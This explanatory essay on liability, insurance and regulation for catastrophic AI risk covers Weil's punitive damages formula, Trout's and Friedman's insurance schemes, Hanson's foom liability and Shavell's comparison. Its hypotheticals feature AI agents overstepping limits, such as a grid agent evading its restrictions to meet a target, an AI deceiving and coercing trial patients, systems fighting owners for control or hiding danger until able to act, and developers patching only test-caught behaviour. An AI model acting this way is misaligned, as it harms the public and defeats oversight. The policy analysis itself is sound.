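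Trout also argues that the companies leading the AI race are likely to be those that most underestimate AI's dangers, since more worried companies would have slowed down. Compulsory insurance makes such a company pay a premium based on someone else's estimate of the risk. If insurance were voluntary, the riskiest developers might be the most eager to buy it, which would raise the price for everyone.

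Trout's reason for suggesting a cap of around $200 billion is less convincing. Trout argues that a much higher cap would only lead developers to do less, without making them more careful. But suppose the precaution in the example cost $300 million a year. A company with $200 billion of cover would save only $200 million by taking it, so it would refuse, even though society would still gain $500 million. Making developers do less might also be desirable if an activity's expected harm exceeds its benefits, which is Weil's argument for strict liability.

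Scale is also a problem because nuclear owners can spread a large bill over 95 reactors, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. If five of them shared a $200 billion loss equally, each would owe $40 billion, about 240 times the most a nuclear owner can owe per reactor.

Trout's 2025 study recommends a much smaller requirement, perhaps $2 billion for each of the leading developers. The policy would have to cover named catastrophes, including infrastructure failure, and come from an insurer with a strong credit rating. After speaking to insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured, but doubts that the market would supply much more than $500 million. Developers could fill the gap by forming a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government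 could force insurers to create a joint pool of the kind they created for nuclear power.

In the example, taking the precaution would save the developer only $2 million a year on $2 billion of cover at a fair price. Even if precautions cut the price from 10 per cent of the sum insured to 6 per cent, the developer would save $80 million, still well short of $150 million. Trout's later plan therefore depends mostly on what the insurer would do besides setting a price, such as inspecting developers, paying for safety research and refusing to insure dangerous practices.

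### Friedman's plan to share the excess

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other leading developers must cover the rest. Similar schemes already protect insurance customers in American states, where surviving insurers help pay the claims of one that has failed.

A formula would set each developer's share according to its riskiness, judged by factors such as the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Suppose a disaster costs $120 billion and the developer responsible can pay $50 billion. Four other developers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent would cover the remaining $70 billion by paying $28 billion, $21 billion, $14 billion and $7 billion. If the disaster cost $500 billion, they would owe $180 billion, $135 billion, $90 billion and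 $45 billion, which might bankrupt some of them too.

One objection is moral hazard, since a company might take more risks if its competitors would pay for the consequences. Friedman's main answer is that competitors would pay only after the company had used up its own money. In the example, the company would still have $50 billion to lose, so it would have no less reason to be careful than it has today.

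Friedman recognises that letting a developer fail could do further damage. The developer might be close to an important advance in safety, or a less scrupulous company might buy its technology and hire its staff. He therefore also considers making the others pay before the developer is bankrupt, perhaps once damages pass a fixed sum. The developer could then have to repay them over time.

Friedman adds that moral hazard already exists, because a judgment-proof company leaves its victims to bear the harm it cannot pay for. Under his plan, that excess would fall on competitors, which can help prevent the harm. In the example, the precaution would still save the developer only $50 million a year, but it would save the other developers up to $450 million, so they could profitably pay for it. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices, share safety tools and submit to outside audits,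 and he suggests an antitrust exemption so that they can do so without legal risk.

There is some evidence from the nuclear industry that companies will police each other when they share a risk. Plant operators belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. According to Trout, when one utility did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's two most senior executives lost their jobs. But most nuclear utilities at that time served separate areas, so they had little to lose by letting others inspect them, while AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely.

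The formula also needs work because computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure how big a developer is. A developer could reduce its share by shrinking, but not by testing its models more carefully. Friedman acknowledges that the plan only divides damages that a court has already awarded, so it does little if courts rarely hold developers liable. In the blackout, the developer of the grid agent's model would owe nothing for most of the lost business, so the other developers would owe nothing for it either.

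### The government as insurer of last resort

A government can pay for disasters that would bankrupt a whole industry. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares how countries pay for harm from vaccines, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage. For catastrophes such as nuclear accidents, Tran finds that private insurance can help but the state often has to cover losses above a certain level. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should do the same for AI, because it is less clear that every private AI product benefits the public the way vaccines do.

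The United States created a backstop of this kind for terrorism. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout. A 2002 law requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government pays part of their losses after a very large attack. The government charges insurers nothing in advance, so the backstop makes insurance easier to buy but gives nobody a financial reason to reduce the risk.

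A flat levy has the same drawback. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a tax on each barrel of oil, which careful and careless companies pay at the same rate. Trout thinks such a fund is reasonable only alongside strict regulation. American law takes roughly this approach to the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The government covers their liability up to $16.6 billion per accident, but it can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their directors and employees can face criminal penalties.

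The government could also charge each developer according to its risk. Trout favours this for disasters that private insurers won't cover. The table compares it with the other options, assuming that every insurer's premium equals the expected loss and fully reflects the precaution.

| Arrangement | What victims of the $500 billion disaster could collect | What the developer would save each year from the $150 million precaution |
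|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $50 billion | $50 million |
| $20 billion of private insurance | $70 billion | $70 million |
| Trout's 2024 plan, with a $200 billion cap | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Friedman's plan | $500 billion, if the other developers can pay | $50 million, plus up to $450 million for the others |
| Public fund with a flat levy, once the developer's own money runs out | $500 billion, if the fund is large enough | $50 million |
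| Full government insurance, priced to risk | $500 billion | $500 million |

On these figures, government insurance priced to risk is the best option, because the developer saves exactly as much as society does. But officials would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and some of the world's richest companies would press them to keep the estimate low. If officials put the yearly risk at 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, the developer would pay $100 million a year for cover that should cost $1 billion.

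The arrangements can also be layered, as in nuclear law. A developer's insurance could pay first, then the developer's own assets, then other developers, and finally the government. Weil and colleagues favour compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, combined with higher punitive damages aimed at disasters too large to insure.

### What insurers cover now

Most AI accidents so far fall under insurance policies that companies already had. Technology companies usually carry errors and omissions insurance, which covers customers' losses from faulty work. General liability policies cover injuries and damaged property, and cyber policies cover some losses from security breaches. Few of these policies mention AI, but according to Trout, insurance brokers expect them to cover most or all of the AI failures seen by 2025, partly because courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour.

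Insurers call this exposure "silent AI", and some are trying to end it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of business policy. If the integrator in the blackout had a policy with such an exclusion, the families of the twelve dead might be left with only what its $5 million in assets could pay.

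Other insurers see AI as a new market. The Canadian company Armilla began selling policies for AI failures through Lloyd's of London in 2025, and Tran reports that major insurers are testing policies for losses from chatbots' false statements. Such losses are fairly easy to insure because they are mostly small and separate, so an insurer can learn from each one and price later policies better.

The failure of a power grid is much harder to insure against because thousands of customers would claim at once. Trout considers it "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, so a shop's cyber policy would probably not pay for a day's business lost to the blackout, even if an AI agent caused it. Policies also limit the payment for any single error, however many people sue over it. If the integrator had $5 million of cover for each error, the insurer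 would pay at most $5 million to all the families combined.

Many cyber policies exclude physical damage, and many property policies exclude damage from cyber incidents. The water utility whose pumps the bank's agent ruined could therefore be uninsured for its $2 million loss, unless it had bought cover for physical damage caused by cyber incidents.

Insurers also exclude war, and cyberattacks have made that exclusion difficult to apply. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments attributed to Russia, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay because they considered the attack an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against the insurers in 2023, finding that the exclusion was meant for military action, and they settled with Merck in January 2024. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required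 its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

An AI agent could make disputes over the war exclusion harder to resolve. The exclusion might apply if a foreign government's hackers directed an agent to attack a grid, but it should not apply if the agent did so while pursuing an ordinary task, because no government would be responsible. Investigators may be unable to tell which happened. In most American courts the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, so that uncertainty would help the customer, unless the policy also excluded infrastructure failure.

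### Could insurers price the risk and reduce it?

Trout's 2025 study finds that insurers have a good record with dangers they have thought about and a terrible one with those they have not. Nuclear accidents were among the dangers they had thought about. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming one serious accident for every 400 years of reactor operation, while the leading government report had estimated one for every 20,000. In 1992, researchers compared both figures with actual accidents and found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

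Cyber insurers have also coped with some large losses. NotPetya cost the insurance industry about $3 billion, but American cyber insurers spent only 32.4 per cent of that year's premiums on claims and related costs. By contrast, before September 2001 insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Few insurers foresaw what long pandemic lockdowns would cost.

Although insurers have certainly thought about AI and power grids, their record with nuclear and cyber risks is weak evidence that they could price a $200 billion policy, because the policies behind that record limited or excluded the very worst losses. Last year's accident figures would also be of little use in estimating this year's risk, since a developer may replace its AI model several times a year, whereas a nuclear reactor may run for decades with the same basic design.

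Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to judge which developer's model is safer. They could still set premiums by a company's size and the industries it serves. That would discourage risky business in general, but the developer in the example would not lower its premium by taking the $150 million precaution. The insurer could instead make the precaution a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to use more than a password to log in. If the law barred uninsured developers from operating, the developer would have to take the precaution even if its premium stayed the same.

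The evidence that insurance reduces harm is mixed. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance seems to reduce disasters such as oil spills and storage tank leaks, but it sometimes increases small, frequent pollution. Mutuals and specialist insurers generally get the best results. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects every plant it covers, and charges more where it finds problems. Its ratings broadly agree with the federal regulator's. But the regulator inspects the same plants and can shut them down, so it is hard to know how much of the industry's safety is due to insurance.

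Insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid liability instead of preventing accidents, and Trout reports that some cyber insurers have done so. This is more likely under negligence law, because courts judge a company partly by what its competitors do. A single insurer covering every leading developer could therefore reduce its costs by keeping standards low across the industry. Strict liability would remove most of this incentive, because the insurer would have to pay even if the developer's practices were normal for the industry.

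Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents and would probably gain from compulsory insurance, although it did not fund the study. The case for outside insurers is still reasonable, because the largest developers could otherwise comply by using a captive, an insurer that they own and that covers only them. Their premiums would then stay within the group, and only people working for the developer would check the models' safety.

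## Can a company be made to pay for a disaster that nearly happened?

Suppose an AI agent that controls part of a power grid bypasses its restrictions and blacks out a city for an afternoon. The victims win $50 million in damages, which the developer can easily pay. Engineers then find that the same flaw could have shut down the national grid for months, at a cost of $1 trillion. Under ordinary tort law, the developer pays nothing for that risk, but the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks it should.

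### Weil's argument

Weil (2024) made the proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. It has four premises.

1. Some disasters are too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and the worst might leave no court to order payment.
2. A company that considers only the damages it expects to pay will therefore underestimate the harm it risks.
3. The only cases that can reach a court concern smaller harms, but some of these have the same cause as a possible disaster.
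4. Courts should therefore award punitive damages in those cases, high enough to cover the expected cost of the disaster.

The first two premises restate the judgment-proof problem and are hard to dispute, though someone has to decide what size of harm counts as too large. In a 2024 interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that insurance policies tended to top out at around $10 billion and suggested starting with a low limit. A company that could show $100 billion of cover would owe ordinary damages for harm up to that amount, and punitive damages would account only for the risk of harm above it.

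Weil usually illustrates the third premise with a clinical trial. An AI system has trouble recruiting patients to test a risky drug, so it deceives and coerces them, and some of them fall ill and sue. The system was misaligned but did limited damage, perhaps because its goals did not extend beyond the trial. Its developer could not have been confident beforehand that the damage would be limited. Nor could the developer of a grid agent that evades its limits to meet a target and happens to black out only one city.

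### The formula

Weil gives the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*. The punitive damages S owed to a claimant are:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

In the grid example, the assumed annual chance is 1 in 100 for a contained outage and 1 in 10,000 for the $1 trillion disaster. The table treats all the victims of the outage as one claimant.

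| Term | Meaning | Grid example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Expected cost of disasters too large to pay for | $100 million a year |
| CP | The claimant's ordinary damages | $50 million |
| CT | Expected cost of all the smaller harms | $0.5 million a year |
| EP | How far precautions against this kind of harm also reduce the risk of disaster | 1 |
| EA | The average of EP across all the smaller harms | 1 |

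The result is $100 million × 100, or $10 billion, which is 200 times the ordinary damages. The developer would expect to pay this once a century, which averages $100 million a year, the same as the disaster's expected annual cost.

Such damages could lead the developer to take a precaution it would otherwise skip. Suppose it has $50 billion in assets, and a precaution costing $20 million a year would halve both risks. Society would save about $50 million a year. Under ordinary law the developer would save less than $3 million, because it pays little for outages and can lose only its assets in a disaster. With Weil's punitive damages it would save more than $50 million, so the precaution would be worth its cost.

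Weil is inconsistent about CT. The formula defines it as expected harm, but Weil then writes that estimating it means working out how much harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CT is $50 million and the award is only $100 million. The developer would expect to pay $1 million a year, a hundredth of what the argument requires.

The same problem affects an example in Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). A hundred patients lose $100,000 each in the clinical trial, and a jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million. These sums are right only if the patients were certain to suffer harm and sue. If the chance of that had been one in ten, the company would have expected to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The economists Mitchell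 Polinsky and Steven Shavell, whom Weil cites, argue that damages should rise as the chance of being held liable falls. Applying their principle here would multiply the award by ten and make it much harder for a judge to accept.

### Do small outages have the same causes as disasters?

EP is meant to separate outages connected to a possible catastrophe from the many that are not. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the claimant's kind of harm also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 per cent.

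Suppose half of the contained outages happen because the agent evades its limits, with an EP of 1, and half because it misreads a sensor, with an EP of 0.2, for an average of 0.6. An outage caused by evasion would carry about $16.7 billion in punitive damages, and one caused by a misreading about $3.3 billion. The developer would pay five times as much for misaligned behaviour as for a malfunction, so it would have a reason to work on the more dangerous problem first. But the claimants would have to prove which had happened, and investigators often can't tell.

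This weighting divides N among the claims without reducing the total. If misread sensors caused every outage, EP and EA would be equal and the developer would owe the full $10 billion each time, even though better sensors would do little to prevent the disaster.

A developer might also suppress the small failures without reducing the large risk. In the AXRP interview, Weil described how a company whose tests reveal a dangerous tendency in a new model could be tempted to train away only the behaviour that the tests caught. This is far cheaper than waiting until researchers understand the underlying problem, but it would almost certainly not fix that problem.

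The formula offers some protection against this. If a cheap patch halves the chance of a contained outage but leaves the chance of the disaster unchanged, CT also halves and the award for each outage doubles to $20 billion, so the developer still expects to pay $100 million a year. This works only if the jury knows that outages have become less likely, and only while the developer can afford the award. Once outages happen less than once every 500 years, the award exceeds the developer's $50 billion in assets, and preventing more of them saves it money. If it prevents them all, it pays no punitive damages, even though the disaster is as likely as before.

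Weil accepts that this could happen but sees no strong reason to expect it. Research on power grids provides one. In 2003, Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and colleagues used computer models of transmission networks and found that efforts to prevent small blackouts could sometimes make large ones more frequent.

Hiding the small failures would cost companies even less. OpenAI and Anthropic already decide for themselves whether to notify organisations affected by their agents, and the prospect of $10 billion in damages would give them a much stronger reason to stay silent. Weil's proposal would therefore probably need a law that makes companies report incidents.

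### What if there is no warning?

Punitive damages can deter a disaster only if smaller accidents are much more common than the disaster. In the table, the yearly risk of the $1 trillion disaster stays at 1 in 10,000 while the number of contained outages varies.

| Contained outages per disaster | Punitive damages per outage | Multiple of ordinary damages | Could a developer with $50 billion pay? |
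|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion | 20 | Yes |
| 100 | $10 billion | 200 | Yes |
| 10 | $100 billion | 2,000 | No |
| 1 | $1 trillion | 20,000 | No |

Weil's rule of thumb is that punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, but probably can't deter the most extreme risks if there are only ten. If the largest insurable loss is $10 billion, dealing with a $1 trillion disaster takes at least 100 warnings per catastrophe.

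AI agents have given plenty of warnings so far, including the dozens of losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI. Those agents were not good at avoiding notice, or had no reason to try. A more capable system with larger aims might behave well until it could do serious damage, and Weil most wants to deter companies from building such a system.

Weil replies that even a dangerous system may be impatient, have narrow goals, or try to take control and fail, and that the developer can't be sure in advance that it won't. Weil adds that the scheme can work without anyone paying punitive damages, because a company that expects to pay them will try to avoid the accidents. But the threat of damages won't deter managers who are confident that no small accident will happen. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that the mechanism does not work for risks that are unlikely to produce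 warnings. For those risks, Weil suggests that governments may have to approve AI systems before release, as they do with drugs.

### Who estimates the probabilities?

A jury would estimate N after hearing experts from both sides. It would have to decide how a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated the risk when the company trained or released the model. The jury should not raise its estimate merely because an outage happened, but the way the system failed may show what the developer ought to have known.

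Weil wants the experts to rely on model evaluations. For each way a system might cause a disaster, one set of tests would estimate the chance that it is able to, and another would estimate the chance that it would do so if able. If the grid agent has a 1 in 100 chance of being able to shut down the national grid, and a 1 in 100 chance of doing so if able, the risk is 1 in 10,000. Adding up the risks for all the ways the experts have thought of gives a minimum for N.

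Nobody has enough experience of such systems to say with confidence whether the true figure is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the difference amounts to $9 billion per outage. Weil replies that a regulator deciding which precautions are worth their cost also has to estimate the risk, and must do so before any system has failed. This is fair, but a regulator who requires an interlock needs to know only that the risk is large enough to justify spending half a million dollars a year.

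Weil also argues that individual juries' mistakes matter little if juries are right on average, because companies respond to the amount they expect to pay. This argument is weaker when there are few cases. A developer that expects one outage in a century will face at most one jury, and jurors whose own city has just lost power may not be neutral. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects court estimates to vary so widely that companies might gain more by spending on lawyers than on safety.

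Trout would have the government survey experts, including the developers, and charge each developer a fee for every large training run. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly, as long as most others do too. To stop a developer from understating its own risk, officials could ignore its answers when they set its fee. The fee would not depend on an outage, so a developer would still owe it for a system that gave no warning. But the method rewards agreement among experts, who may all be wrong, and Trout acknowledges that it needs more testing.

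A jury also needs to know which losses to include before it can estimate the damages from the disaster. Weil proposes that courts award in advance the damages they would have awarded after the disaster if they could. But courts would not award damages for lost business, and all other losses made up only 7.7 per cent of the total in the earlier blackout example. If the same proportion applied to the $1 trillion disaster, the punitive damages for each contained outage would fall from $10 billion to about $770 million.

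In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, but the damages don't include the value of the life to the person who died. Weil told AXRP that the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would therefore be zero. Weil doubts that any court would reach that result, and wants legislatures to change the rule.

Finally, some executives don't believe in the risk, so the threat of damages might not influence them. Weil, like Trout, would therefore require developers to buy insurance. But several states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure themselves against punitive damages.

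### Legal limits on punitive damages

In most American states, a claimant can win punitive damages only by proving malice or something close to recklessness. Weil considers this much harder to prove than negligence and wants to drop the requirement, because a disaster does the same damage whether or not anyone was reckless. The incidents of 2026 have probably made recklessness easier to prove against some developers. A company that has lost control of its agents dozens of times can hardly claim that it didn't know the danger if it tests another one without proper isolation. The requirement would still protect a developer from punitive damages if it took every known precaution and released a dangerous system anyway.

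The US Constitution's Due Process Clause also limits the amount by forbidding "grossly excessive" punitive awards. Courts consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what penalties the law sets for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that awards of less than ten times the ordinary damages are more likely to be constitutional. At nine times, the grid developer would owe $450 million for an outage, so it would expect to pay $4.5 million a year for a risk that costs $100 million.

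There have been exceptions. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award to a company that had suffered only $19,000 in ordinary damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost that company far more. This looks like a precedent for making a developer pay for harm that might have happened.

In a case about a smoker's death, the Court narrowed the kind of potential harm that punitive damages can reflect. An Oregon jury had awarded Jesse Williams's widow $821,000 in ordinary damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages, after her lawyer asked it to think of all the other smokers in the state. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), available on Justia, the Court held 5–4 that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit. It added that the potential harm in cases like *TXO* means potential harm to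 the claimant. A jury may still consider the danger to the public when it decides how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was.

After the grid outage, a utility that would have lost its whole network in the larger disaster might be able to count that potential loss toward punitive damages, but not the losses everyone else would have suffered, which make up most of the $1 trillion. Colby (2008) called the *Williams* ruling "revolutionary" because American courts had until then routinely used punitive damages to punish harm to society as a whole. The Oregon courts nevertheless eventually upheld the widow's award on other grounds, at nearly 100 times her ordinary damages.

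Weil thinks a statute might satisfy the Constitution by warning companies in advance. That would answer the Court's concern about fair notice. But the Court also objected that a defendant cannot contest the claims of people who are not in court, and that jurors would have to guess the number of victims and how badly they were hurt. Jurors would have to guess even more about a disaster that never happened. A legislature could perhaps avoid the problem by making the charge a civil penalty that the state collects for the public, though the Constitution also prohibits excessive fines.

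A penalty would also prevent a few claimants from receiving enormous windfalls. Weil suggests sending part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety. Some states, including Oregon and Indiana, already keep a share of punitive awards.

Weil doesn't expect judges to make these changes by themselves. They have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's principle in more than 25 years, and when state legislatures change tort law, they nearly always make suing harder. Weil hopes that lawmakers willing to consider a moratorium on AI development may find expensive lawsuits moderate by comparison.

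Many countries do not have punitive damages. German civil courts award only compensation, and in 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce the punitive part of a California judgment. Japan's Supreme Court did the same in 1997. English courts allow punitive damages only in a few situations, for example when the defendant calculated that breaking the law would earn more than it would cost in compensation. An American victim might therefore be unable to collect a $10 billion punitive award from a developer that kept its assets in Germany or Japan. Weil proposes treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments, but countries have been least willing to enforce punitive ones.

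### Hanson's checklist and Trout's trigger

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar scheme in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and wanted a rule that would cost little if the danger turned out to be small. He reasoned that the worst scenario requires so many things to go wrong that partial failures should be far more common.

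Developers would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. They would owe damages of D = (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm to the victims and lawmakers choose M and F. N, which has a different meaning from Weil's, is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
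- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values had changed greatly;
- it fought its owner for control of itself;
- it stole other people's property.

Suppose the grid agent deceived its supervisors, whose monitoring was negligent. Three conditions then apply: the system's agency, its deception and the negligent monitoring. If M is $10 million and F is 2, the developer owes $60 million × 8, or $480 million. If F is 5, it owes $60 million × 125, or $7.5 billion.

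A jury could apply Hanson's formula without estimating the probability of a disaster, though lawmakers would in effect make that estimate when they chose F. In the AXRP interview, Weil called the formula arbitrary because it gives every condition the same weight and treats matters of degree as yes-or-no questions. Jurors might well disagree about whether a grid agent performs a wide range of tasks, and if F were 5, a yes would multiply the damages by five. Weil's formula targets the risk more directly, but a company could predict its damages more easily under Hanson's. Weil accepts that a legislature could write a simple formula into law if researchers found a good one.

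A blog post with the same title, *foom liability*, argues for Hanson's approach over a pause or ban on advanced AI. It proposes requiring the most ambitious developers to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Trout estimates that insurers could supply about $20 billion of coverage, which is less than most of the amounts in that range.

Trout's plan for capped developer liability also covers near misses that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. But if the contained outage qualified, the developer would owe its victims their $50 million and nothing extra for the disaster that did not happen. The deterrent would have to come from the insurance premium.

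Trout's wording also creates a threshold, because the disaster must be one that "easily could have" happened. In the example there are 100 contained outages for every disaster, and lawyers could argue for years over whether that ratio meets the test. Weil's formula avoids that argument because a smaller risk leads to a smaller award. Weil also rejects the nuclear model behind Trout's plan because a liability cap leaves the worst losses with the public. Weil thinks that is tolerable for nuclear plants, which regulators know how to make safe, but not for AI.

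### When nothing was damaged

If an interlock blocks the grid agent's command and nobody loses power, a negligence claim would fail because it requires actual damage, even though the danger was the same as in the outage. Under Weil's formula, the company would owe nothing, because the claimant's ordinary damages would be zero. Under Hanson's, it would still owe something, because M is always positive, but he presented the formula as a rule for cases in which an AI system has harmed someone.

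Some philosophers would say that people on the grid were harmed anyway. Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that people have an interest in not being exposed to danger, and that exposure makes them worse off even if they escape injury. People do pay to avoid risks, for instance by buying safer cars. Stephen Perry disagrees. If the danger passes and the person never learns of it, their life has gone exactly as it would have without it, so it is hard to say what they have lost. John Oberdiek takes a middle position. Someone who walks through a field of hidden traps and happens to miss them all is not injured, but whoever set the traps took away safe paths that the walker was entitled to have. On that view, a developer can wrong people without materially harming them.

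Even if Finkelstein is right that risk is itself a harm, a claim for damages would be a poor remedy. The $100 million yearly cost of the grid risk comes to about 30 cents for each of 330 million Americans. Drivers also impose small risks on pedestrians, and courts could not process a claim for every such risk. If people collected for the risk and then again for the disaster, the developer would pay twice for the same danger. Weil uses the size of the risk to decide how much the developer should pay, which does not require risk to be a harm. The injured claimants receive the money only because they are the ones in court.

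American courts mostly agree with Perry. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people's files as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that more than 6,000 of them could not sue for damages in federal court, because the agency had not sent their files to anyone and the risk that it might have done so was not enough.

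State law has some exceptions. A landowner can sue a trespasser who does no damage, and in 1997 Wisconsin's highest court upheld $100,000 in punitive damages against a company that dragged a mobile home across a couple's field, although their ordinary damages were only one dollar. Computers have less protection. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court held that unwanted emails were not a trespass to a company's computers because they neither damaged the system nor stopped it from working. A trespass claim over an AI agent that enters a utility's network, looks around and leaves might fail for the same reason.

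The utility would still have to find out what the agent had done. Some states let people exposed to a toxic chemical recover the cost of medical tests before they fall ill, and a court could treat an inspection of the network similarly. Suppose the court awarded the utility $100,000 for the inspection. If such intrusions had a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and were the only smaller harm, Weil's formula would again produce punitive damages of $10 billion, now 100,000 times the ordinary damages, but the developer would owe nothing if there were no inspection bill.

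## What can be required or stopped before any harm occurs?

People can sue for damages only after someone has suffered a loss. Legislatures can act sooner by requiring precautions and fining companies that skip them, and a judge can sometimes order a company to stop before anyone gets hurt. Economists have long studied when these measures work better than the threat of damages.

### Shavell's comparison

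*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two approaches on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each costs to run.

Liability usually makes better use of what companies know than regulation does. A company tends to know its own risks better than an official, and it will act on that knowledge if it expects to pay for accidents. A regulator often has to write one rule for everyone. Suppose ten utilities use grid agents, and an interlock costs each of them $0.5 million a year. The interlock would reduce expected harm by $2 million a year at each of five utilities, but by only $0.1 million at each of the other five. The regulator can't tell which utilities are in which group, although each utility knows its own.

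| Rule | Who installs an interlock | Yearly gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, if utilities expect to pay for all the harm | The five that need it | $7.5 million |
| A regulation requiring interlocks | All ten | $5.5 million |
| Liability, if utilities expect to pay for a fifth of the harm | None | Nothing |

If utilities expect to pay for less than a quarter of the harm, none of them buys an interlock, and the crude regulation does much better. A company may expect to pay too little because it has few assets, but in the invented blackout even a very rich utility would expect to pay far less than a quarter, because most American courts would award nothing for about 92 per cent of the loss.

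A company may also never be sued, for example if a water utility whose pumps fail does not learn that an AI agent was involved.

Liability costs less to run than inspection, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while inspectors must be paid even in years without accidents. The United States has roughly 3,000 electric utilities, so inspecting every AI system they connect would be expensive. But only a few companies train the most capable models, and inspecting those companies would cost little compared with the damage a bad model could do.

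Companies' private knowledge also gives them less of an advantage over regulators with AI than with most products. The developer has seen the model's test results but not the substation where the agent will work. The utility's engineers know the substation, but they don't know the model, and neither group can reliably predict what the agent will do. A regulator that collects reports from every utility might notice a pattern before the developer or any single utility does.

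Shavell concludes that the law should rely mainly on liability to control the risks behind typical tort cases, but should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. On that view, damages may be enough when an AI agent wrongly takes someone's place in a fitness class, but an agent that can shut down a city's infrastructure would also need direct constraints.

Regulation and liability can also work together. If a regulator required the interlock and courts still awarded damages, a utility with an unusually fragile grid would have a reason to do more than the minimum. It would lose that reason if complying protected it from being sued.

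### Harm that nobody can repair

Arnold's principle that legal duties should come earlier for irreparable harm also covers harm from a model that its developer no longer controls. The principle is harder to apply when the same agent can do both repairable and irreparable harm. If the grid agent opens a circuit breaker by mistake, an engineer may be able to close it within minutes. If it burns out a large transformer by overloading it, a replacement may take two years or more to arrive. This suggests setting duties for each type of command instead of for the whole system. The utility could let the agent open single breakers and rely on monitoring to catch mistakes, but require an interlock or a person's approval for any command that might destroy a transformer. Engineers would have to classify commands by the harm they could do when the grid is under stress, since opening one breaker on an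 overloaded grid can start a cascade of failures.

### Testing, monitoring and human approval

The earliest duties apply before anyone connects the system. Arnold wanted Congress to make developers test for abilities that criminals could misuse and for signs that a model was acting on its own. Developers would also have to build safeguards that users could not easily remove. Once their models were in use, developers would have to monitor them and repair or withdraw any that posed a continuing risk. An agency would update the requirements as testing improved.

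Congress has not done this, and state laws require less. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) covers infrastructure that an AI system wholly or partly controls. The deployer must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers recognised standards, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but only "after deploying the system". A utility could therefore connect an agent before considering what might go wrong.

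The original bill would also have required deployers to have a way to disable the AI system and return to human control within a reasonable time, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The shutdown requirement was probably more useful than the policy requirement, because engineers can test whether a shutdown works, while a company can write a policy without changing how it operates. Legislators had other priorities, as the text of Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) shows. It presents the law as a "Right to Compute Act" and opens by praising computing's contribution to growth and national security.

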